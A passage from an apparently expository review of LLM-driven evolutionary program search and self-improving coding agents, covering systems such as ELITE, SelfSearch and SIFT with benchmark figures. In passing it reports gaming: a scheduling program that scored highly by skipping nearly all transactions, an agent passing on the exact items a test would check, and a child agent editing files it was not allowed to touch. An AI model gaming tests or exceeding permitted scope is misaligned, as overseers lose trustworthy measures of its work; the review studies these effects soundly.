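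The median chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was only six edits long on the mathematical tasks and four on ALE-Bench, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. This helps explain why fresh sampling does so well. If a good program is only a few edits away, a capable model may be able to write it in one go.

#### Which edits raised the score

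A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type was changing a number, such as an optimiser's step size, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for edits that made code more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm.

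The models didn't concentrate on the kinds of edit that helped most often, which suggests their proposals were only loosely directed. The figure for libraries is the least reliable, because it covers only 104 edits and this was the only type for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's. Changing numbers also had some use, since such edits were 1.32 times as common among new best programs as among all edits.

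#### Code that kept coming back

In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added restored something the same lineage had already deleted. In one run, a child changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a descendant changed it back a few rounds later. The line was then deleted and restored again.

Pelleriti and colleagues note in their appendix that the 30% includes lines that differed only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, although they describe the restored lines as exact copies. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate during a run, and restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it was a mistake. Still, a designer who remembered earlier attempts would probably repeat fewer of them, and these models usually had no access to the lines deleted earlier in their lineage.

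#### Replaying the breakthroughs

The researchers took 36 programs that had set a new best score and, for each, gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they almost never reproduced the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

The prompt therefore contained much of what was needed for a good program, and the exact program was partly luck. We should expect the replays to score lower, because the researchers picked the originals for being unusually good. The 76% also doesn't measure how much the new edits added. If the parent program already had 76% of the breakthrough's score, a replay could match that without improving anything.

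#### Tuning without understanding

The last test measured how much of a run's progress came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a model list up to eight numbers worth tuning in each, and left the rest of the code unchanged. An ordinary optimiser then had 24 tries at finding better values, using the scores so far to decide what to try next.

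Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases, the researchers compared the tuned program with the best one from the whole evolutionary run, and it matched or beat that program in 13. On one task about placing points, the full run scored 0.521, while a program taken from the middle of the run scored 0.886 after tuning.

Much of the later progress on the mathematical tasks therefore didn't need directed proposals from a model that could reason about code. An optimiser could make this progress instead, but it needed scores at every step.

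#### Public and private scores

ALE-Bench has public tests that guide the search and private tests that the search never sees. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 system-problem pairs on the private tests. They counted nine pairs in which both scores improved and another nine in which the public score rose but the private score fell. In most of the rest, the private score did not change.

Six of the nine falls were 200 rating points or less, but some were very large. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, even though ShinkaEvolve's public score had gone up. A search can therefore raise the public score and still select a program with a lower private rating.

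### When steering by score pays off

The 1/p calculation assumes that one proposal can succeed on its own. Suppose instead that a good program needs four separate advances, each with probability p. If an evaluator can recognise each advance and the search builds on it, the search needs 4/p proposals on average. If every program is written from scratch, one of them has to contain all four advances at once, which takes 1/p⁴ attempts on average.

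A proposal that builds on earlier programs uses more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than one written from scratch, because the prompt contains those programs. In experiments by Oved, Pony and colleagues (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, 2026), it used about six times as many. The table includes this difference.

| Chance of each advance | Proposals when building on advances | Their cost, in fresh programs | Fresh programs needed |
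|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 120 | 625 |
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 27 | 1.5 |

Selecting during the search takes about one-fifth of the resources when the proposing model succeeds 20% of the time, but three times the resources when it succeeds 50% of the time. If the search needed more steps, selecting along the way would also be worthwhile with better models. We should therefore expect it to help most when the path to a good program is long or the proposing model is weak.

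Oved and colleagues' results fit the first part of this prediction. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and did slightly worse in one. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. They attribute the larger gains to a long path of improvement, where editing a good program keeps making it better.

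On a scheduling task, one evolutionary method's advantage over sampling was 2% after the researchers excluded programs that skipped transactions. Before that, the method had scored five times as high as sampling, the biggest advantage on any task, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

These margins may understate the value of evolution. By the end, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while the evolutionary methods were still improving. A small percentage can also matter a lot when the aim is to set a record. In the circle problem, for example, the simple grid with one extra circle is already within 4% of the best known packing.

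The evidence on weaker models is less clear. On the three computer-systems tasks, evolution's average advantage was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value of steering depends on the model, but Oved and colleagues didn't show that Gemini was the weaker proposer. *EvoFlux* (2026) used much smaller models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and its guided search barely beat random draws, by 3.94 to 3.91 with one model and 2.45 to 2.39 with another. However, the draws came from candidates that the guided search had produced, so the comparison doesn't test guided search against fresh sampling.

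Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, isolated the effect of building on the best program found so far. Their method asks a model for a batch of edits to that program and replaces it whenever an edit does at least as well. The comparison method always edits the starting program. Both made the same number of model calls, using open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

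Building on the best program clearly helped with circle packing, where it set a record among published methods in under five hours. It also gave the best results on a problem about overlapping functions, but made no clear difference on a problem about sets of whole numbers. Adding archives, separate populations and methods for encouraging variety brought no significant further gain. Beck and colleagues tried most of these additions on the overlap problem, which needed the fewest rounds of improvement, so they may still help in longer searches. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, always editing the top scorer did worse than the standard selection rule.

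The same trade-off appears in mathematical proof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. The agent writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can confirm a complete proof but can't rank unfinished ones by promise, so the researchers had another model compare them and used its rankings to decide which to develop.

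They then gave the nine solved problems to simpler agents that worked independently, and these also solved all nine. The evolutionary agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. It could also use AlphaProof, a specialised proving system, so the savings may not have come entirely from evolution. The comparison covered only problems that the evolutionary agent had already solved, so it couldn't show whether the simpler agents would have solved any that the evolutionary agent had not.

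Each simple agent kept revising its own draft, using Lean's error messages and notes from earlier attempts. It went back to the previous draft only if the new one failed a validity check, so it never used a score to choose between drafts. This worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with smaller models the agents solved none of the nine problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the evolutionary agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve.

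## Can coding agents improve themselves with no task scores at all?

Independent sampling ignores scores during the search but still needs them to pick the winner. In the autumn of 2026, two groups went further by letting coding agents rewrite themselves for ten rounds without scoring any version until the search was over. Both ended up with better agents than they started with. Another group kept the scores but relied partly on a model's assessment of the code.

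### Judging an agent by reading its code

In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) address the cost of testing new agents. Running a new agent on 50 Polyglot exercises cost them about $6, while having a model compare the code of two agents cost about 4 cents. In their system, SIFT, a judge model compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest earlier ones by reading their source files, without access to any tasks or results.

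SIFT turns these comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

chance that the judge prefers i to j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

It finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses so far. It then ranks the agents twice, by strength and by task score, with 0 for the best, and draws parents with a probability proportional to

e^(−(judge rank + score rank)) / (1 + times already chosen)

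SIFT still selects agents partly by their task scores, but the judge supplies half of the ranking, so an agent that ranks first with the judge and third on tasks is as likely to become a parent as one with the opposite ranks. Until a new agent's own test finishes, SIFT uses its parent's score, which lets it build on a promising agent without waiting for the test.

With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT reached 29.8% on the full Polyglot benchmark without a judge and 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Three more runs with the judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%.

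The judge was sometimes a better guide than the score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent in one search solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged 28.1% in three full tests, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred solved 18 of 50 during the search and averaged 36.7% in the full tests. The judge had inferred from the code alone that the top scorer's main addition, a tool for verifying answers, probably did nothing on a default run.

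These results depended on giving a capable judge enough information. When the judge saw complete files, its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.68 with their Polyglot scores, compared with 0.40 when it saw only the list of changes. In the strongest runs, the judge was also a better model than the one solving the tasks.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried a much cruder kind of foresight. A linear formula predicted an edit's worth from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit's text. Its predictions had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. Still, with GPT-4o the search found agents that scored 87.0% on held-out programming problems, compared with 84.2% when the formula used the parent's score alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was within noise. Like Campbell's inner filters, the formula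 got its foresight from earlier evaluation. It was fitted to test results from 96 earlier edits, which took more than 70% of the testing budget on these problems.

### How ELITE builds a successor

ELITE, the system by Ren and colleagues, uses no task scores in its improvement loop. At the start of each round, a model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. For each one, it names a limitation in the code, a mechanism to address it and the conditions a finished version must meet.

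The agent builds each proposal from a fresh copy of the same parent. Simple scripts then check that each of the seven children compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. Children that fail are excluded from later steps.

Next, in the merging step, the model reads a summary of every child, shortlists one to three, and reads their changes in full. It looks for mechanisms that work together and leaves out those that overlap, conflict, add needless complexity or seem unfinished. It then rewrites the chosen changes as one consistent revision of the parent, rather than pasting them together.

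A stricter check of the merged agent also tests its main sequence of steps and the format of its tool calls. If the agent passes, it becomes the parent for the next round; otherwise, the old parent stays.

Merging can combine improvements from different children, which picking a single child can't do. In one round of the DeepSeek run, one child had changed the command-line tool to report exit codes, the numbers that show whether a command failed, but the tool timed out on very long output. Another child's tool could read very long output but reported no exit code. The merged tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct exit code.

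The model can also repair a proposal while merging it. In a run with a different model, one child had added a tool that replaced text even when the match was inexact. When asked to change a setting called timeout_s, which was not in the file, the tool changed timeout_ms instead. The merged version ignored only differences in trailing spaces. Finding this fault did not require a benchmark task, because it was visible in the code.

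### ELITE against two systems that use scores

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues), which rates an agent by its descendants' test results. All three started from the same simple agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to edit agents and solve tasks. The scores in the table are averages over three runs.

| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
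|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Average | 62.7% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Task runs during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The SWE-bench Pro row favours the two older systems, because the same 60 tasks guided their searches. None of the three searches used the other two benchmarks. On these held-out tests, the older systems ended within about 1.3 points of the starting agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot.

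On both held-out benchmarks, each of ELITE's three runs scored higher than all six runs of the other systems. ELITE scored 72% to 74% on Verified and 68% to 72% on Polyglot, while the other systems scored 62% to 68% and 62% to 66%. But every run used the same 50 tasks on each benchmark, and the Verified tasks all came from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, so repeating the runs can't show whether the lead would hold on other tasks.

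A second comparison, using Qwen-3.7-Plus, showed a similar pattern. ELITE raised the Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 48.3%, but it scored highest on both held-out benchmarks. The two older systems had only one run each with this model.

The differences in time and cost are harder to interpret. The hours partly reflect how Ren and colleagues configured each system, because ELITE could build seven children at once while the Darwin Gödel Machine made one edit at a time. Although ELITE spent less money, the reported rates imply that it attempted about 80 edits in a run, compared with about 59 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 25 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. We can't tell how well the Darwin Gödel Machine would have done with 80 edits.

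### Taking ELITE apart

Ren and colleagues also tested versions of ELITE with one part changed, again using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of these results rest on a single run.

| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Average | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% | 3 |
| Picks one child by task score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% | 1 |
| Picks one child by a model's judgment | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 1 |
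| Picks one child by SIFT-style comparisons | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 67.7% | 1 |
| Builds all seven proposals together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 1 |
| Makes one proposal per round | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 1 |
| Makes changes without structured proposals | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 1 |
| Has no validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% | 3 |

#### Choosing a child by its score

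Scores seem to have helped on the benchmark they came from. In every round, one version ran all seven children on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best. Its final agent solved 55 of the 60 Pro tasks (91.7%), about four more than ELITE solved on average. On Polyglot, though, it scored two points below the starting agent. This is consistent with the search having partly adapted to the Pro tasks, but one run on 50 Polyglot exercises is weak evidence.

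This version also lacks merging, so it differs from ELITE in two ways. A cleaner test of what scores add would keep the merging step and let a merged agent replace its parent only if it scored higher. Ren and colleagues don't report that version. If it beat ELITE on held-out tasks as well, scores would still be worth collecting, even though agents can improve without them.

#### Choosing a child by judgment

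When a model read the code and picked one child, the average score was 71.8%, above the starting agent but below ELITE. With SIFT-style comparisons, the agent did well on the two SWE-bench sets but scored 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent. SIFT itself also runs its agents on tasks, which might have exposed such a loss, but this version used only the judge and had no way to measure it.

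#### One proposal per round

The version with one proposal per round is the closest in the table to plain deliberate inheritance. The model proposes a change and builds it, and the next round starts from the result as long as it runs. This raised the Pro score by 21.7 points. The archive-free version of the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine worked in much the same way but gained only three points on its benchmark. Much of the difference may come from better models, although the tasks and procedures also differ.

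On Verified and Polyglot, however, the one-proposal version scored exactly the same as the starting agent. ELITE's average rose from 70.5% with three proposals per round to 74.8% with five and 76.1% with seven, then levelled off at 75.6% with nine. These are all averages of three runs, so they are more reliable than most of the other comparisons.

#### No validity checks

Removing the validity checks did the most harm, leaving the agent worse than it started, and this result also comes from three runs.

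The checks are very simple, given how much they matter. In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first check rejected 7 of 48 children. Six were false alarms from an overly strict test of data types, and the seventh had edited files it wasn't allowed to touch. The final check rejected two of seven merged agents, one for making tool calls out of order and one for exceeding a limit on calls. The final check probably accounted for most of the benefit, because a faulty child is only one of seven sources for a merge, while a faulty merged agent becomes the parent of all later agents.

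The checks can also miss faults. After the search, Ren and colleagues tested all seven children from that run's first successful round. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on Pro, and one scored 3.3%. Judging by the recorded reasons for rejection, the checks probably missed its fault. Yet the merged agent from the same round scored 81.7%, so the model either detected the fault while reading the code or left that child out for some other reason.

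Merging seems to have helped in other rounds too. On a sample of ten Pro tasks, the merged agents from the five successful rounds solved 68% on average, compared with 48% for the children they came from. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the merged agent did better in all five rounds.

### SelfSearch learns from its own editing

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) replaces scores with records of the agent's own editing sessions. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, what each call returned and the final changes. The next agent reads such records and looks for signs of trouble, such as a failed edit or a result that was cut short. It then revises a copy of its own code, and the revised copy carries out the next editing session.

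The search runs two lineages in parallel for ten generations. In the "capability" lineage, the instructions are to create new tools or procedures that overcome a limitation. In the "adaptive" lineage, they are to find better ways of changing course when a plan fails. Each lineage has access to the latest records from both, so a good idea from one can be used in the other.

Nothing in the loop compares a new agent with the one before it. The agent can run local tests of its own edits, and the host program checks that the finished copy has the required interface. Yang and colleagues then tested the last agent in each lineage, so their main results involve no final selection either.

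They ran the search once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models. In each case, a stronger model did the editing and a cheaper one solved the benchmark tasks.

| Benchmark | Models | Starting agent | Capability lineage | Adaptive lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | GPT | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| | DeepSeek | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | GPT | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
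| | DeepSeek | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GPT | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve final scores are higher than the starting agent's, one is the same and one is lower. With GPT, the capability lineage solved ten more Terminal-Bench tasks than the starting agent, but the adaptive lineage solved only one more and gained nothing on Verified. Several of the other gains are also only a few tasks. Each model family had only one search, so we don't know how often a new search would do as well.

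#### Were the records useful?

Yang and colleagues tried two reduced versions on SWE-bench Verified. In one, the agents couldn't read the earlier records. In the other, the starting agent did all the editing. These are the average scores of the two lineages:

| Version | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 74.6% | 83.8% |
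| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full version did best with both model families, and the reduced versions with GPT finished slightly below the starting agent. But the full version's lead over them is only about two to four tasks out of 120, and each result again comes from a single search. This is weak evidence that the records, or an editor that improves over time, made the difference.

In the DeepSeek search, agents used the records to correct a bad change that had been passed on. In generation 5, the adaptive lineage changed its search tool to shorten long lines by keeping only the beginning and the end, which removed any matching text in the middle. In the next generation, the capability lineage found this problem in the record and centred the excerpts on the match. The adaptive lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the repair in generation 7. The agents could correct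 the fault without a score because using the tool had revealed it.

This kind of correction can only fix faults that show up while an agent is editing itself. It can also steer the search toward changes that make self-editing easier. In the GPT search, much of the work in generations 6 to 10 went into a tool for reading the records of earlier sessions. The final agents never used that tool in the 269 benchmark tasks that Yang and colleagues checked.

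#### Against a small amount of scoring

Yang and colleagues also ran two searches guided by scores, one that always revised the latest agent and one that kept an archive. Each search made ten revisions and scored every new agent on ten development tasks. On 110 other Verified tasks, both SelfSearch agents scored 87.3% with DeepSeek models, compared with 86.4% for the archive search and 81.8% for the latest-agent search. With GPT models, the capability agent scored highest, at 78.2%, but the adaptive agent scored 75.5%, lower than both searches and the starting agent.

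SelfSearch was cheaper, at $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with GPT, compared with $7.53 to $12.35 for the four searches that used scores. But ten tasks are a poor test. If an agent solves 80% of tasks in the long run, its score on ten tasks would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. SelfSearch did about as well as searches that chose between agents using very noisy scores, but we don't know how it would compare with searches that tested agents carefully.

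### The filters that remained

Neither system compared agents by task performance, but both kept several other filters. The validity checks are the most obvious, and ELITE's gains disappeared without them. The agents could also run code as they edited and fix errors before passing the change on.

ELITE's merging step also selects among ideas when it leaves some proposals out. In SelfSearch, the agent makes one revision per session, so it does most of this selection in its reasoning before it writes any code.

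The models' training was a further filter, applied before either search began, and the changes the models made suggest how much it mattered. Within three generations, both GPT lineages in SelfSearch had added tools for replacing exact text and for viewing a range of lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine had arrived at the same kinds of tool by testing agents, and Yang and colleagues note that these tools resemble designs other researchers had already found effective. Some of what looks like foresight may therefore be recall of solutions that people had found by trial and error.

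The researchers also did some of the selecting. Yang and colleagues refined their instructions over several pilot searches, reading the agents' records and code but not running benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' default of seven proposals per round is also the setting with the highest average score. If researchers make such a choice after seeing benchmark results, scores influence the loop's design even though the loop never receives them. A method that made agents worse would also have been less likely to appear as a paper.

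Sₜ, the information that each update draws on, still contained pass-or-fail results in ELITE and editing records in SelfSearch. Neither system used it to compare how many tasks each agent solved, so this information did not bring task scores back into the loop.

### Weak starting agents and short runs

The agents in both main experiments had a lot of room to improve. They began with a command line and an editor that could only replace whole files, much like the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four updates added a net five points, or three tasks, and the score fell after two of them.

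In the first update, six children, each with a different improvement, all scored 17 to 23 points more than their parent. If each had fixed a separate weakness, we might expect merging them to produce a much larger gain than any one of them, but the merged agent scored about the same as the best children. Perhaps the starting agent had a problem on these tasks that many different edits could relieve, or perhaps its score of 60.0% was somewhat low by chance. Either would make the first update look more impressive than it was.

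Ren and colleagues also tried a better starting point, an established scaffold called mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten rounds, its Pro score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, with gains of eight points on Verified and six on Polyglot. This is one run, but the improvement was gradual, with the Pro score reaching 73.3% after the first accepted update and 80.0% after the third. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 89.9% for the same model on SWE-bench Pro. Ren and colleagues used only 60 tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even this starting point was some way below the best available.

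SelfSearch is a better sign that these methods can reach a high standard. Its DeepSeek capability agent, produced by a search that cost about $4, solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (82.0%) with a higher reasoning setting and looser limits. That tied with Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

An agent can score higher without a better design by using more computation on each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should compare evolved scaffolds with the original agent given more computation. Extra spending can't explain most of SelfSearch's gains with DeepSeek, because the average cost per task fell on all three benchmarks. The costs that Ren and colleagues give for ELITE cover the search, so they don't show whether extra computation per task explains its gains.

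Neither experiment shows what would happen over hundreds of rounds. An idealised case shows why that matters. Suppose that one edit in seven breaks the agent, the damage is permanent and nothing filters the edits. The chance that ten edits in a row leave the agent intact is

(6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. One in seven matches the single very bad child in ELITE's first successful round, but real rates vary widely. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code.

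| Share of breaking edits that a check catches | Agent intact after 10 rounds | Agent intact after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 87% | 24% |
| 99% | 99% | 87% |

A check that is good enough for ten rounds may therefore be far too weak for a hundred. The calculation leaves out repairs, and the search tool in SelfSearch shows that agents do sometimes fix earlier mistakes. But an agent can only repair a fault if it notices it and can still edit code.

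With only 60 tasks, we can't be sure whether ELITE's two small dips in score were real. A few small losses do no lasting harm as long as the agent's edits help on average. That may be easy while the agent still lacks a decent editing tool, and harder once it has made the familiar improvements.

ELITE keeps only one lineage, so if a bad update passes its checks, it cannot return to an earlier agent. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive to make this possible. The search would then need a way to tell that the earlier agent was better, and they hope to do this by reading the code too.

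## Can notes, skills and training data be handed on without testing them?

ELITE and SelfSearch passed on edited code. A successor can also inherit written lessons, instructions for particular jobs or, if its model is retrained, training data that an earlier version wrote. Code is easier to check because running a broken tool often produces an error message, whereas a wrong sentence in a set of notes reads as well as a right one.

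### Skills from people and skills from models

A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as analysing flood risk or reading financial filings. Curated skills, which contributors had taken from public repositories or based on their own experience, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

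With three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills. One agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A second agent, which had no access to the first agent's reasoning, then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
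| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. But the curated skills had been through much more selection. Reviewers ran agents with and without them, and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. Only 87 of 400 submissions were accepted. The table therefore compares tested skills with untested ones as much as it compares people with models, and some of the gain from curated skills comes from this selection. Even after the filtering, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

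Li and colleagues read some of the logs to find out what had gone wrong. In one task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. According to the inherited skill, the scan was in millimetres, and the skill included a script to convert the units. Both agents that received it ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the original test may have partly caused the failures.

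Other failures had little to do with the content of the skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the run before the second agent had produced anything. In 10 of 12 logs from Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the skills. Ignoring the skills can't explain the drop, since an agent that ignores them should do about as well as one that has none. The clearest success was misleading, because the first agent had written down the exact items that the test would check and passed them to the second agent.

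The size of the deficit is uncertain. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which agents' own skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the agents wrote each skill for a task they had already seen and used it immediately, rather than building up a library over many tasks. But neither version showed a benefit from passing on untested skills.

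Models can produce good skills through automatic optimisation. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate on the same benchmark of 60.7% with automatically optimised skills, 56.4% with curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the agent had simply written for itself. Model-written skills seem to be weak when they are unrevised first drafts.

### Instruction files for a codebase

Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to run its tests. Agents can write these files themselves, and the companies behind the agents recommend this. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the practice with four combinations of agent and model. They used 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones, whose developers had added their own files.

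Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second, where the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these effects was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' (p = 0.038). Each agent attempted each task only once, so this is modest evidence that people write better files. Model-written files had a clearer effect on cost, making each task 20% to 23% more expensive.

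The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned a package manager called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but they didn't reach the files relevant to the task any sooner or solve more tasks. Using a stronger model to write the file didn't reliably help either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) later found no effect with two frontier agents on real code changes. In the failures it examined, the agents lacked the skill to write the change, and knowing more about the project would not have helped.

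An agent would have trouble noticing a loss this small. At a success rate of about 50%, distinguishing a two-point loss from chance takes roughly 5,000 runs of each version, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same tasks. A lineage could collect many slightly harmful instructions, and the higher bill might be the only sign. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out model-written files for now and testing human-written ones before adopting them.

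### Notes that an agent takes after trying

In both of these studies, the models wrote their advice before anyone had attempted the task. Notes based on experience have done better. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) describes a system called ACE that keeps a growing list of lessons. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns these into short entries for the list. The model's parameters never change.

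ACE was tested on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the starting agent averaged 42.4% on the test tasks. After collecting lessons from separate training tasks, it averaged 59.4% if the system could see the correct answers during training and 57.2% if it couldn't, so most of the gain didn't depend on the answers. But the system could still see whether the agent's code had run or failed, which gave it a lot of information about each attempt. The editing records in SelfSearch provided similar guidance.

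On a second benchmark, FiNER, a model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 categories and gets no error message when a label is wrong.

| ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | FiNER |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4% | 70.7% |
| Notes from training tasks, with answers | 59.4% | 78.3% |
| Notes from training tasks, without answers | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| Notes taken during the test, without answers | 59.5% | 67.3% |

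Without the correct answers, nearly all of the gain on FiNER disappeared, and notes taken during the test made the model worse. But GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points in the same conditions, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gained 3.9. ACE also raised DeepSeek's score on a test of financial calculations from 67.5% to 83.0% without the answers. Missing answers are therefore not always a problem, but a model that can't tell whether it was right may write down its own mistakes as lessons.

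In another FiNER experiment, the researchers deliberately added harmful lessons. Adding them at every step lowered accuracy to 66.7%, below the score with no notes. Adding them at every fifth step lowered it only to 76.1%, about two points below the undisturbed system. The notes can therefore remain useful despite a fair number of bad entries. However, the undisturbed system was the version given correct answers, so the good lessons were unusually reliable.

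### SEAL: training data with and without selection

Changing a model's parameters is a more permanent way to hand on information. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The researchers train the model on the passage and these statements, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it again.

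An outer loop adds selection. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five versions of the list. The researchers train a separate copy of the model on each version and keep the list whose copy answers best. They then train the original model to write lists like the 50 they kept, and repeat the procedure once. They try each version three times, so one round takes 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end chips.

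Zweiger and colleagues tested the result on 200 new passages with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. They trained the model either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
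| Passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |

This comparison separates directed change from selection better than most of the experiments with coding agents do, because the same model writes the same kind of data in both cases. When the model trained on one passage at a time, adding its own untested statements raised the score 6.2 points above training on the passage alone, and the outer loop added another 7.3. When it trained on 200 passages together, the untested statements added 8.8 points and the loop only another 2.8.

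How much the loop helped also depended on the instructions. When asked to rewrite the passage in several ways, the model scored 49.4% without selection, more than it had reached with the original instructions after two rounds of the loop. The loop then raised this to 55.6%. Across five sets of instructions, the loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, with the biggest gain for the instructions with the lowest starting score. As with AlphaEvolve's cheaper model, selection partly made up for weaker proposals.

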